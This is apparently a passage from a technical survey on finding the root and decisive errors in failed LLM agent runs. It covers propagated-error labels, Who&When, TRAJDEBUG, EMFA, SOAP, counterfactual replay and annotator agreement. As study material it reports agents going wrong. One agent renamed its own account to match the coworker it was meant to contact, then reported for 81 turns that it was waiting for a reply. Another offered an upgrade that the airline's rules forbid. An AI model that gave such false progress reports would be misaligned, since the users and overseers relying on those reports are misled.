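Guo and colleagues tested this on 450 cases from customer service, data analysis and document processing, and 63% of the failed steps counted as propagated. On 150 human-annotated cases, the method identified the correct root cause 72% of the time, compared with 38% for the same judge without the graph. Pairs of human experts agreed 81% of the time. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, with GPT-4o as judge. These models are all from 2024, so the exact rates may not hold for current systems. Accuracy was lower on outside data, at 61% for retail and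 55% for airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench.

The wrong attributions fall into three groups:

| Why the method named the wrong root cause | Share of wrong attributions |
|---|---|
| Several independent failures met at one step | 41% |
| The true cause was at least three steps back | 33% |
| The true cause scored just above the threshold | 26% |

The largest group arises because the method attributes an error to only one parent, even when two separate mistakes caused it. The last group shows how sensitive the method is to the threshold. If the judge rates a misreading as almost acceptable, the method misses it and attributes the error to a later step.

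In 72% of the wrong answers, the method picked a step within one arrow of the true cause. Searching all earlier steps for the lowest score raised accuracy from 72% to 75%, but it also raised false attributions from 6% to 14%. Engineers who used the system found that checking distant steps that hadn't caused the error wasted more time than the extra accuracy saved.

The method can also label a step a propagated failure when it contains a new mistake. Step 8 of the rebooking run repeats the price from step 4, so step 4 is one of its parents. The method would call step 8 a propagated failure, although the agent had also ignored a new tool result. The 63% is the share of failed steps with at least one failed parent, and some of those steps probably contain new mistakes. The method can miss inherited errors too, because its judge scores most steps relative to the input they received. The polite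 request for consent in step 5 might pass and not count as a failure.

To check the attributions, Guo and colleagues took 30 failing runs, replaced the supposed root cause with a correct output and scored the later steps again. The later steps scored better in 26 runs. This supports a connection between the failures, but the judge may also have given the later steps higher scores because the earlier steps looked better.

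Separate records take more work. Wang and colleagues fill in 38 fields for each run, including the origin of the error, the points where the agents reused it and any attempt to fix it. Even with a language model as annotator, they completed records for only 96 of the 203 runs they had prepared.

### The distance from origin to symptom

How much the choice of scheme matters depends on how long errors persist. Wang and colleagues measured this in 88 runs from Who&When, a public collection of failed multi-agent runs. The median distance from the step where the error entered to the step where the failure became visible was 5.5 steps, or 67% of the run. A few very long runs raised the mean to 17.9 steps and the maximum to 126. The errors usually came early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run.

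The median distance in the collection was 18 steps for Magentic-One, where one agent directs specialists for browsing, files and code, and 5 steps for CaptainAgent, where a manager assembles a team of experts for each task. Much of this difference comes from run length. The median run had 33 steps in Magentic-One and 9 in CaptainAgent, so both distances are a little over half of a typical run.

The kind of mistake may also matter. The median distance was 5 steps for invented facts, 6 for bad decisions and 8.5 for observations that an agent misread or dropped, though the last figure comes from only ten runs. Wang and colleagues suggest that other agents usually accept an invented fact and report it within a few turns, whereas a misread observation stays in use for longer. The misread price in the rebooking run took four steps to reach the customer's final receipt.

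An early error almost automatically has a long distance, because the symptom is defined as the step where the agent gives its faulty final output or where the run ends. The distances therefore do not measure how long an error remained undetectable. In 68 of the 95 failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the symptom appeared. In 32 of those 68, the evidence was already there when the error occurred, as when the agent misread the displayed $180 surcharge.

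Wang and colleagues also counted the points in each run, between origin and symptom, at which an agent reused the faulty information. The median was five, and no run had more than eight. If those counts are complete, the two wordings of the error-propagation rule could produce very different labels in long runs. A rule based on reliance would add a few −1 labels, while one that covers the whole workflow could add more than a hundred. The gap may be smaller in practice, because an annotator can easily record a long repetitive loop as a single reuse.

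### Whether work built on a mistake deserves −1

Fan and colleagues argue that their rule avoids giving undeserved credit. With local labels, an agent that misreads a price and then efficiently charges the customer gets more +1 labels than one that misreads the price and stops. A policy trained on such labels could learn to keep going after an error. Under the rule, each further step based on the wrong price gets another −1 until the error is corrected or the subject changes.

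The later steps are usually partly at fault too. Among the 68 runs with contradicting evidence, the agents acted on it in 7. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on anyway. Agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 of the 95 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the faulty information. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. A labeller can reasonably count each step based on such a belief as another missed chance to check it.

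That defence is weaker for the other 27 runs, where nothing contradicted the error before the end. It also leaves open how many times one mistake should count. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to get information from a coworker called Alex Turner. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The rule would label all of those turns harmful, which is more than 80% of the agent's 98 actions. Local labels would also become negative as the agent kept repeating a failed approach, but the first few turns of waiting would have been reasonable if the message had reached the right person.

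Repeated counting can also mislead researchers about why agents fail. In AgentProcessBench, 32% to 65% of the steps in failed runs are labeled −1, depending on the source of the task. Fan and colleagues conclude that failure results from an accumulation of local mistakes rather than a single wrong action. Their labels cannot establish this, because the average failed HotpotQA run has about five steps, and one uncorrected mistake at step 2 could make four of them negative. Local mistakes may well accumulate, but showing this would require local labels or a record of which errors were inherited.

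The other main objection is that a PRM trained on enough cases like step 5 might learn to score requests for consent poorly. Asking for consent before spending a customer's money is good conduct, yet the step gets −1. The danger is smaller if the PRM detects the misread price, since it can then learn that the fault lies in asking for consent to the wrong amount. If it misses the misreading, it has only a reasonable request labeled −1 to learn from. The rule's usefulness may therefore depend on the strength of the model that applies it. When Fan and colleagues tried the rule for choosing between trajectories, it helped two judge models and hurt a third.

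Zhao and colleagues instruct judge models to score each step from −1 to +1, giving an original mistake between −0.8 and −1 and a step that merely propagates it about −0.6 to −0.8. This keeps some of the penalty for propagated errors while marking the origin as worse. But the judges also use the same scale to express confidence, so a score of −0.7 could mean an inherited error or a new one that the judge was less sure about. The reduced penalty also does little about repeated counting, because three propagated steps at −0.7 still add up to a larger penalty than the mistake that caused them.

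There is a stronger case for using the propagated label to choose between finished runs, since a booking at the wrong price should not improve a run's score. The local label is more informative for finding out what an agent does badly. AgentProcessBench gives each step only one label, so its users cannot tell from the labels alone whether a −1 marks a new mistake or continues an old one.

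## Telling the first error from the one that decided the outcome

A label of −1, whether for a new mistake or an inherited one, doesn't show whether the step cost the agent the task. People who look for "the" error in a failed run may mean any of these:

- The **first error** is the earliest step labelled −1.
- The **decisive error** is the earliest step whose correction alone would have turned failure into success.
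- The **visible failure** is the step where the bad result comes to light, such as a wrong final answer.

In the rebooking run, the misread price in step 4 is both the first error and the decisive one, and the failure becomes visible in step 8, where the agent reports the wrong charge. Suppose instead that the agent had also searched for flights on the wrong date in step 2, then repeated the search with the right date in step 3. Step 2 would then be the first error, but step 4 would still be decisive, because correcting step 2 would not stop the agent from misreading the surcharge in step 4.

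A judge scored by FirstErrAcc, which rewards finding the first error, should name step 2 in this version. But a developer who wants to prevent overcharges has to fix step 4. An alarm at step 8 comes after the money has gone. A successful run can contain a first error but never a decisive one, because there is no failure to reverse.

### Defining the decisive error

The formal definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* For a run τ, let Z(τ) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistaken action at step t, replace it with a correct one, keep everything before it and let the later steps follow from the change. The result is a new run τ^(t). Then

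Δ_t(τ) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(t)) = 0, and Δ_t(τ) = 0 otherwise.

More than one step can have Δ_t(τ) = 1, so the target is the earliest:

t* = min{t : Δ_t(τ) = 1}.

The original version also names the agent that acted at step t, because it covers systems in which several agents take turns.

After a step is corrected, Zhang and colleagues have the later actions "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this removes the difference between the first error and the decisive one. In the altered rebooking run, correcting the date in step 2 and then making every later action correct would also remove the misread price, so the harmless slip in step 2 would count as decisive. The definition only works if the correction itself causes every change in the later steps. The team probably meant this, since it asked its annotators to pick out the mistakes that led directly to the failure.

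Some failed runs have no single decisive error. If the agent had misread the price and rebooked the wrong passenger, the task would still have failed with only one of those mistakes corrected. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the target as the smallest set of steps that would make the run succeed if corrected together, although it concentrates on cases where one step is enough.

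### Who&When and the first attempts to automate the search

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, the collection of failed multi-agent runs, around their definition. Of its 184 runs, 126 come from teams that CaptainAgent assembled separately for each question, and 58 come from Magentic-One. The questions come from GAIA and AssistantBench, a set of time-consuming web tasks. The CaptainAgent runs have at most ten steps, while the longest Magentic-One run has 130.

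Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels, or about 27 minutes per run. They marked between 15% and 30% of their own annotations as uncertain and settled these by discussion. They read the logs to work out what a correction would have changed, but did not rerun the agents.

Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways of prompting a model to find the responsible agent and the decisive step:

- **All-at-once** gives the model the complete log and asks for both answers.
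- **Step-by-step** reveals the log one step at a time and stops as soon as the model reports a mistake.
- **Binary search** asks which half of the log contains the mistake, then divides that half again until one step remains.

With GPT-4o as the judge and no access to the correct answer to the task, the results were poor:

| Method | Right agent, CaptainAgent | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, CaptainAgent | Right step, Magentic-One |
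|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| All-at-once | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Step-by-step | 26.0% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |

On the CaptainAgent runs, all three methods found the right step less often than random guessing would. Showing GPT-4o the correct answer raised accuracy to 25.5% for step-by-step and 24.0% for binary search, but all-at-once stayed below chance, at 12.5%.

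All-at-once did best at naming the agent, which requires an overview of the run. Zhang and colleagues think it did badly at identifying the step because models struggle to retrieve one detail from a long text. Step-by-step stops at the first mistake it finds, so it picks the wrong step whenever it finds a harmless mistake before the decisive one.

Combining the two methods helped somewhat. The combination used all-at-once to pick an agent, then step-by-step to search only that agent's steps. It found the right step in 12.3% of the Magentic-One runs, compared with 7.9% for step-by-step alone, but used 1.7 times as many tokens. On the longest logs, with more than 90 steps, all three basic methods scored close to zero.

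Newer models do much better with a plain prompt. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin et al., 2026) tested seven of them, giving each the complete log without the correct answer. The models found the decisive step in 29% to 47% of the CaptainAgent runs and 12% to 28% of the Magentic-One runs. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the Magentic-One runs and tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro for best on the CaptainAgent runs.

### An airline run with nine mistakes

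Finding the decisive error is hard partly because a failed run usually contains many real mistakes. Qi and colleagues had three annotators mark the local errors in 50 failed runs. Counting only errors that all three marked, they found 381, or 7.6 per run. The agent later repaired 62% of the errors other than the decisive one in each run. Another 31% persisted to the end, and 7% went unrepaired but affected nothing. These shares are rough because the annotators often disagreed about what became of an error (Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among several annotators, was 0.38).

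One of the team's examples comes from the airline tasks in τ²-Bench. A customer wants to move both flights of a return trip by a day and upgrade to business class if the upgrade fits within $200. The agent changes the flights without trouble, then calculates that upgrading both would cost $408. The customer asks about upgrading only the outbound flight. At step 25, the agent offers to do this for $152, although the airline requires the same cabin for every flight in a reservation.

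The agent submits the upgrade at step 27. The system prices both flights in business class, for a total of $725, and the payment fails because the gift card does not hold enough. The agent decides that the payment method is at fault, tries several others and finally hands the customer over to a human. Qi and colleagues count customer messages and tool results as steps, which makes the run 49 steps long. Their method found nine separate mistakes:

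| First appears at step | Mistake | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Ignores the departure times the customer asked for | A suitable flight turned up anyway |
| 13 | Leaves a $30 insurance fee out of its sums | Resolved, but only after more than half the run's length |
| 15 | Claims that travel insurance waives change fees | Resolved |
| 21 | Asks for more details when the budget is plainly too small | Resolved |
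| 25 | Offers to upgrade only the outbound flight | Led directly to the failure |
| 33 | Proposes a split payment that the booking tool does not support | Persisted, as a consequence of step 25 |
| 35 | Tries to pay with a certificate worth too little | Resolved |
| 37 | Reuses a payment method that has already failed | Resolved |
| 39 | Keeps retrying one gift card without asking why it fails | Persisted, as a consequence of step 25 |

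The first error is at step 9, the decisive one is at step 25, and signs of failure appear from step 27 onwards. Correcting the search at step 9 or the sums at step 13 would not have removed the offer of two cabins in one reservation, which the airline does not allow. Correcting the payment errors would not have helped either, because the airline would reject that reservation with any payment method. If the agent had explained the rule at step 25, the customer could have chosen between keeping economy and paying $408.

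Step 25 is the earliest point where a correction would have been enough, but probably not the only one. The agent could still have checked the rule at step 27 and withdrawn the offer. Qi and colleagues reached their verdict by reasoning from the log, without a rerun to confirm either possibility.

Their method, TRAJDEBUG, automates this reasoning. A model first looks for contradictions and must quote both the mistaken words and whatever they contradict, such as an instruction or a tool result. It groups the contradictions into separate mistakes, then judges whether the agent resolved each one and whether it had a lasting effect on the outcome. A mistake that the agent resolved can still be a candidate if the repair took more than half the run, since the agent may have had too little time left. In the airline case, the model grouped 15 contradictions into nine mistakes, kept four as candidates,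 and chose step 25, as the human annotators had.

Qi and colleagues also built TRAJERRBENCH, which has 400 failed customer-service runs from τ²-Bench and 86 failed programming runs from SWE-Bench Pro. With the open model Qwen3-235B, TRAJDEBUG found the decisive step in 52.8% of the customer-service runs, while a plain prompt to the same model found it in 42.8%. In the programming runs, which average 120 steps, the figures were 24.4% and 17.4%.

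A plain prompt to Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well on customer service, at 52.5%. That score may be inflated, because the annotators had seen suggestions from Gemini and two other models before choosing their labels. Gemini's suggestion matched the final label in 76.8% of the customer-service runs. Gemini had more information when it made those suggestions than when it was tested, but the labels may still be biased towards its interpretation of the logs.

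Finding the decisive step more accurately also improved repairs only slightly. When Qi and colleagues had the agent retry its failed tasks with TRAJDEBUG's diagnoses, average success across three sets of tasks rose from 78.1% to 88.9%. A plain request to find and explain the error raised it to 87.3%. Some retries would have succeeded anyway, and the comparison included no retries without advice, so neither figure shows how much the advice helped.

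### Tracing blame backwards

A plain prompt leaves the judge model to separate causes from consequences by itself. Several newer methods make the tracing explicit.

FALAT first has a model describe how the task should go. The model receives the question and the wrong final answer but not the steps in between, so the agent's faulty reasoning cannot influence the description. Steps that depart from the description, or look wrong on their own, become candidates. Rafi and colleagues then have the model use six labels to describe how each later candidate relates to each earlier one. The examples below come from the altered rebooking run, in which step 2 used the wrong date in its search.

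| Label | Meaning | Effect on blame | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | The later step builds on the earlier one | If the earlier step was wrong, blame goes back to it | Step 5 asks for consent to the price from step 4 |
| Redundancy | The later step repeats the earlier one and adds nothing | The repetition drops out unless it contains a new error | The agent quotes $80 again before the customer answers |
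| No influence | The later step does not use the earlier one | Blame cannot pass between them | Step 7 answers the baggage question |
| Error shift | The later step adds an error or changes the old one | The later step stays on the list | Step 8 contradicts the new $180 charge |
| Correction | The later step repairs the earlier one | The earlier step drops out if its effects end there | Step 3 searches on the right date |
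| Dead end | Nothing later uses the result | The step drops out unless other evidence ties it to the outcome | The agent looks up a fare and never mentions it |

The model keeps up to three candidates and judges whether fixing each one would have made the run succeed. It then compares its choice with the two steps on either side, because models tend to stick with a plausible answer once they have settled on it. In a test with GPT-5.4 Mini, removing the six labels lowered step accuracy from 42.0% to 37.3% on the CaptainAgent runs and from 22.2% to 18.8% on the Magentic-One runs. Removing FALAT's summaries of the log at different levels of detail lowered accuracy more, by 10.3 and 5.0 points.

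*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes EMFA, which works back from the visible failure. A model finds the step where the bad outcome appears and traces the information used there back to the steps that produced it. The model then reads these steps in order and marks where an error enters, spreads, changes form or ends. For the rebooking run, the resulting propagation graph would lead from step 8 back to step 4 and leave out the baggage answer.

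Agents can also fail by getting stuck in loops without passing on false information, so EMFA looks for loops separately. It takes up to two candidates from the graph and two from the loops, then asks a model which repair would have made the run succeed.

With GPT-4o, EMFA found the decisive step in 50.0% of the CaptainAgent runs and 32.8% of the Magentic-One runs. When a model chose the candidates directly, without the graph or the loops, accuracy fell to 29.4% and 19.0%. Removing only the loops lowered accuracy by 16.7 points on the CaptainAgent runs and by less than two points on the Magentic-One runs.

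In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) present SOAP, which runs the log through an open model and reads its internal activity instead of asking a model for a verdict. The method is meant to correct for "downstream contamination", where the consequences of a mistake look worse than the mistake itself. For example, a slightly wrong tool argument may attract less attention than the error messages that follow.

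The method first gives each step s_t a score S(s_t), which is high when the model's representation of the step differs in a certain way from that of ordinary steps. Failed runs supply the reference for what is ordinary, since most of their steps are sound. SOAP then passes some of each later step's score back to the steps it drew on. Let w_{i,t} be the share of attention that the model pays to step i when it reads step t, relative to the other earlier steps. The addition for step i is a weighted average over all later steps,

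B_i = Σ_{t>i} w_{i,t} S(s_t) / Σ_{t>i} w_{i,t},

and the final score is S(s_i) + γB_i, where γ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that step 4 of the rebooking run scores 0.7, step 8 scores 0.9 and B_4 is 0.5. With γ = 0.6, step 4 rises to 1.0 and overtakes step 8, which gets no addition because nothing follows it.

The formula has the awkward side effect of giving the second-to-last step the last step's full score, however little attention connects them. Only one step comes after the second-to-last, so the weight cancels out. In the rebooking run, the harmless baggage answer in step 7 would gain 0.54 only because it comes right before the false receipt.

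With a nine-billion-parameter model, the correction raised SOAP's accuracy on the CaptainAgent runs from 39.2% to 47.6%. It added about one percentage point on the Magentic-One runs and less than half a point on a larger collection, so its benefit depends heavily on the data. SOAP also needs some labelled runs. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tuned its settings on a fifth of each dataset and tested it on half, so the Magentic-One test set had 29 runs.

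The published figures for finding the exact step in Who&When, without access to the correct answer, are now close together:

| Source | Method and model | CaptainAgent runs | Magentic-One runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Step-by-step, GPT-4o | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Plain prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.8% | 27.6% |
| Qi and colleagues | TRAJDEBUG, Qwen3-235B | 48.4% | 22.4% |
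| Rafi and colleagues | FALAT, MiniMax 2.5 | 46.0% | 25.9% |
| Rafi and colleagues | FALAT, DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.0% | 29.1% |
| Liao and colleagues | EMFA, GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | SOAP, Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% |

Differences of a few points mean little here, because each Magentic-One run counts for 1.7 points. The setup affects scores more. CHIEF, an earlier method that builds a causal graph of the run, scores 29.3% on the Magentic-One runs in Liao and colleagues' comparison. It scored between 10.3% and 17.0% when Rafi and colleagues reran it with three other models, and as little as 2.3% when Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used a small model. Still, the table shows that careful tracing can make an older or smaller model competitive with a much stronger one given a plain prompt. Even the best method misses the decisive step in about half of the short runs and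 two-thirds of the long ones.

### Replaying the run with one change

All of these methods guess what a correction would have done, and so did the people who labelled the data. Liao and colleagues note that their model-based check is consistent with the way experts labelled Who&When. That makes the comparison fair, but it only tests whether a model shares the experts' opinion. Counterfactual replay puts the opinion to the test:

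1. Restore the run to its state just before step t.
2. Replace the action at step t.
3. Let the same agent carry on to the end, and repeat this several times, because it may act differently each time.
4. Do the same with the original action, as a control.
5. Subtract the control's success rate from the success rate with the new action.

The control is necessary because agents sometimes recover by themselves. Suppose we restore the rebooking run to step 4, replace the $80 quote with the correct $180, and see four of five continuations succeed. We then restore it again with the $80 quote unchanged, and one of five succeeds because the agent happens to check the price before booking. The correction therefore raises the success rate from 20% to 80%, a gain of 60 percentage points, not 80.

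Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, turn this procedure into a benchmark. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action a′ for one step t. Its score is

ρ(t, a′) = (1/k) Σ_j Y_j(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ_j Y_j(t, a_t),

where a_t is the original action, Y_j is 1 if continuation j succeeds and 0 if it fails, and k is 5. The benchmark discards free-text explanations attached to the new action, so that the model cannot slip the agent a plan. It has to change the course of the run with the action itself.

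The agents work in a simulated back office for an online shop, where they handle late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock. A program compares the final records with the correct ones, down to the cent. Because the simulation is deterministic, the team can restore any state by replaying the recorded actions, and they check that every tool result matches the original byte for byte.

Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent tended to repeat. The agent had to fail at least two of three fresh attempts and succeed in at most one of five replays started just before its first irreversible action. That left 62 runs averaging 66 steps, and the agents recovered in only 3.5% of these replays.

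The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, gained 51.3 points over the control. Every model failed on five of the runs. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model diagnoses failures best. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, which lowered the smallest one's score by 15.2 points in a separate test.

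There is a good case for scoring diagnoses this way, because when two different corrections would both have worked, a benchmark with one label per run marks one of them wrong. Who&When Pro (2026), a successor to Who&When, has about 12,000 failed runs across several modalities, according to Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues. But Canale and Soulis count it among the benchmarks that compare a diagnosis with a label.

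Labels can also reward shortcuts. Canale and Soulis cite work by Naagarajan and Streif in which always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks. On failures where a replay could confirm the decisive step, this guess did little better than chance. It would also do badly on Who&When, where the decisive step comes about a third of the way through an average run. In ReplayRCA, forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points.

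Replay can also be used to compare how well models explain failures with how well they prevent them. In a second test, a model monitored 87 runs in progress, including some that would succeed, and could replace one irreversible action just before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing finished runs but the weakest of five models at this live task, scoring 14.5 points lower on the same runs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open model, was one of the two best at the live task. Some models evidently find the decisive error more easily when the failure is already known.

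### Redrawing a step instead of correcting it

ReplayRCA needs somebody to propose a better action, but *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) mostly does not. It restores the run to a given step, has the same agent choose its action again, and lets the run continue. If the share of bad outcomes falls, the original choice mattered. The software can also force a particular action, change a tool result, edit the conversation, or swap in another model.

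Redrawing one step also redraws everything after it, which can make a correct step look like the cause of a failure. Suppose the rebooking agent misreads the surcharge half the time. If we redraw the booking look-up in step 1, the agent reads the price again in step 4, and about half the new runs avoid the mistake. Step 1 then seems to have a large effect, even though it was correct.

Shah's remedy is to pick the latest step where a redraw still has a clear effect (one whose confidence interval excludes zero). He calls this the point of commitment. It can differ from the decisive error, which is the earliest sufficient repair. If the rebooking agent sometimes rechecks the price just before paying, redrawing step 6 could still save the run, so the point of commitment would be step 6 even though the decisive error is still step 4.

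Redrawing works best for mistakes that an agent makes only some of the time. An agent that misreads the surcharge on every attempt will misread it again after each redraw, and the method will find no effect. Most of the failures in ReplayRCA are like this, so finding their causes requires a better action from a source other than the agent.

Some failures require two mistakes. The agent might overcharge the customer only if it misreads the price and then fails to check it before booking. Correcting either step prevents the failure, so testing them one at a time gives each the full blame. Shah divides the blame using Shapley values, which average a step's effect over all combinations of the other steps that could be left unchanged.

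Suppose that each of two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. If both stay as they were, the run always fails. If one stays, it fails 30% of the time, and if neither does, 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. Each step's share is then

½[(0.30 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.30)] = 0.455,

and the two shares add up to 0.91, the whole difference between 100% and 9%. In a simulation with the same total, Shah obtained 0.44 and 0.45 for the two faulty steps and about zero for an irrelevant third. This confirms that the calculation works when the true causes are known. Shah checked the method's accuracy only on such artificial examples, so it remains unclear how well it finds the causes of real agents' failures.

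### Where replay can mislead

Even with a control, a correction can look effective by chance. Suppose a corrected step leads to success in three of five continuations and the original step in one of five. If the correction had no effect, at least three of the four successes would still fall on the corrected side about a quarter of the time. Five continuations of each step can be enough for an average over 62 runs, but they are weak evidence about any single run.

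Restoring the exact state is often impossible outside a simulation. A website may have changed since the original run, and some of the agent's actions cannot be undone. Shah leaves real tools with side effects out of scope for this reason. Many logs also contain each agent's output but not everything the agent had read when it produced it.

The agent may not repeat its behaviour either. Models hosted on shared servers can give different answers to the same input even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, because the order of the arithmetic depends on what else the server is processing. Shah therefore measures how often a replayed model chooses its original action. He found that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed repeated its run exactly. Replay can still be useful when the match rate is low, but the control has to come from fresh runs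 rather than the original log.

When any of several repairs would work, replaying the run doesn't show which step to blame. In the rebooking run, either quoting the right price in step 4 or rereading the price in step 6 should prevent the overcharge. Choosing the earliest step is a convention that suits a developer who wants to stop the error from arising, but someone adding a safety check might prefer the last point before the payment.

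A repair can even work at a step where nothing went wrong. In step 3, the agent searched for flights and correctly received the prices. If we replaced that search with one limited to flights costing less than $100 extra, the $180 flight would never appear, and the agent could not misread its price. The run might then succeed on every replay. ReplayRCA would give full credit for this change, and Canale and Soulis accept that an effective intervention need not target the cause of the failure. Zhang and colleagues' definition excludes it because it covers only corrections to mistakes. A replay can therefore confirm a decisive error only at a step that someone has already judged to be wrong in itself.

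## Checking that annotators agree

Every method described so far relies at some point on a person deciding that a step was wrong. If two careful people often decide differently, a judge model's output can differ from the labels without being wrong. Researchers therefore have more than one person label the same run and measure how often their labels match.

### How people labelled AgentProcessBench

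Fan and colleagues recruited annotators with at least an undergraduate degree in computer science and a year's experience with language models. Each had to pass a proficiency test and complete a tutorial. In pilot studies, annotators had been inconsistent in labelling the more complex tasks, such as those from GAIA and τ²-Bench, so the team gave them the official solutions and suggested labels from DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The team also instructed them to verify every step themselves. Two experts labelled each trajectory independently, then discussed the steps they had labelled differently until they agreed.

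Lightman and colleagues' labellers worked without reference solutions. Supplying them here makes sense because an annotator who has to research a GAIA question unaided may make the same mistake as the agent. But an annotator who knows the answer can see a search going wrong before the agent could have known, which makes it harder to label the steps without hindsight.

### Agreement beyond chance

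The two annotators matched on 89.1% of steps, which left about 930 of the 8,509 to discuss. Raw agreement is high even by chance when one label is much more common than the others. Two people who each gave +1 to a random 90% of steps and −1 to the rest would agree 82% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement we would expect if each annotator kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

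Take the rebooking run under the error-propagation rule. The first annotator gives three steps +1, one step 0 and four steps −1. The second overlooks the misread surcharge and notices only the false receipt in step 8, so six steps get +1, one gets 0 and one gets −1. They agree on five of eight steps, or 62.5%. By chance they would agree on

(3/8 × 6/8) + (1/8 × 1/8) + (4/8 × 1/8) = 23/64, or about 36%,

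so kappa is only 0.41. One oversight produced three disagreements, because steps 5 and 6 inherit their labels from step 4.

For AgentProcessBench, Fan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.767. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement behind it:

p_e = (p_o − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.891 − 0.767) / (1 − 0.767) ≈ 0.53.

So the annotators would have matched on about 53% of steps by chance, and their actual agreement was 36 percentage points higher, out of a possible 47. The benchmark's final labels give a similar estimate of chance agreement. Roughly 63% are +1, 32% are −1 and 5% are 0, and the squares of those shares add up to 0.50, or 50%. The small difference may come from rounding, or from labels that changed during discussion.

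Neither figure measures how well annotators agree on neutral steps. If each annotator labeled 5% of steps neutral, but never the same ones, they would disagree on 10% of steps, which is nearly all the disagreement observed. The real annotations surely overlapped more than this, but a kappa of 0.767 could still be consistent with poor agreement on the label that is hardest for judge models. Separate agreement figures for each label would show whether it is.

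*ProcCtrlBench* (2026) reports agreement by defect type for 200 coding-agent runs, in which pairs of annotators looked for defects in the way the agent worked. Overall agreement was 83% and kappa was 0.65, which implies chance agreement of about 51%. Agreement was 89% and kappa was 0.77 for duplicated steps, which annotators can see where they occur. Agreement was lower for defects visible only in the structure of the whole workflow.

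### The pull of model suggestions

People's judgements tend to shift towards a value they have already seen, an effect called anchoring. If two annotators see the same suggestions, anchoring can raise their agreement without making the labels better.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how GPT-4's suggestions affected 410 crowdworkers who tagged excerpts from community conversations by theme. Without suggestions, the majority label overlapped with GPT-4's on 40% of tags. When other workers saw GPT-4's tags first, the overlap was 81% to 87%. Complete agreement among all five workers rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted the tags in advance. Scoring GPT-4 against labels that its own suggestions had influenced also made it look far more capable, raising its average F1 score, which combines missed and false tags, from 0.47 to 0.79.

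Themes in conversation are more subjective than tool calls, and crowdworkers may be easier to sway than trained experts. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), student annotators accepted suggestions at a steady rate of about 70%, which suggests that they did not become more trusting over time. But *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people with a favourable view of AI let more wrong suggestions stand, even in an objective task. People also made fewer corrections when they had to supply the right answer for anything they marked as wrong.

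Fan and colleagues give two reasons to think that anchoring did little harm in AgentProcessBench. The first is that the final labels matched each of the three models that suggested labels on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps. This rules out wholesale copying of any one model, but it is weak evidence against a milder influence, because we don't know how often the annotators would have matched the models unaided. An unaided match rate of 70% would mean there was no anchoring, while a rate of 60% would mean there was a good deal.

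The other reason is a direct check in which a separate group labelled 100 randomly chosen trajectories without the models' suggestions and matched the original labels on 84.06% of steps. Fan and colleagues compare this with the 89.1% agreement between the original annotators and conclude that the suggestions probably made the work easier without introducing much systematic bias.

The five-point gap is also consistent with some anchoring, and it may understate the difference. The newcomers' labels were compared with labels that two people had already discussed, and an equally skilled annotator should match a settled label at least as often as another person's first attempt. But people without suggestions may miss more errors, and a new group may read the rules a little differently. The people and the materials changed together, so we cannot use the 84.06% to tell these explanations apart.

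A more informative test is whether annotators who see a model's suggestions agree with that model more than annotators who don't. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) ran this test and found that experts were biased towards the model. After the suggestions stopped, the bias persisted in one of its two datasets and faded in the other. Fan and colleagues could run the same test on their 100 relabelled trajectories.

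The result would matter for the benchmark's rankings, because DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 both supplied suggestions and were later among the 20 judges scored against the labels. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) studied a similar case. Trained students corrected the output of two parsers, programs that work out the grammar of a sentence. The researchers then scored each parser against the corrected versions by the share of words for which it found both the right grammatical link and its type.

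| Labels used for scoring | Turbo parser | RBG parser |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person, then reviewed by another | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output, corrected by a person | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output, corrected by a person | 84.4% | 87.9% |

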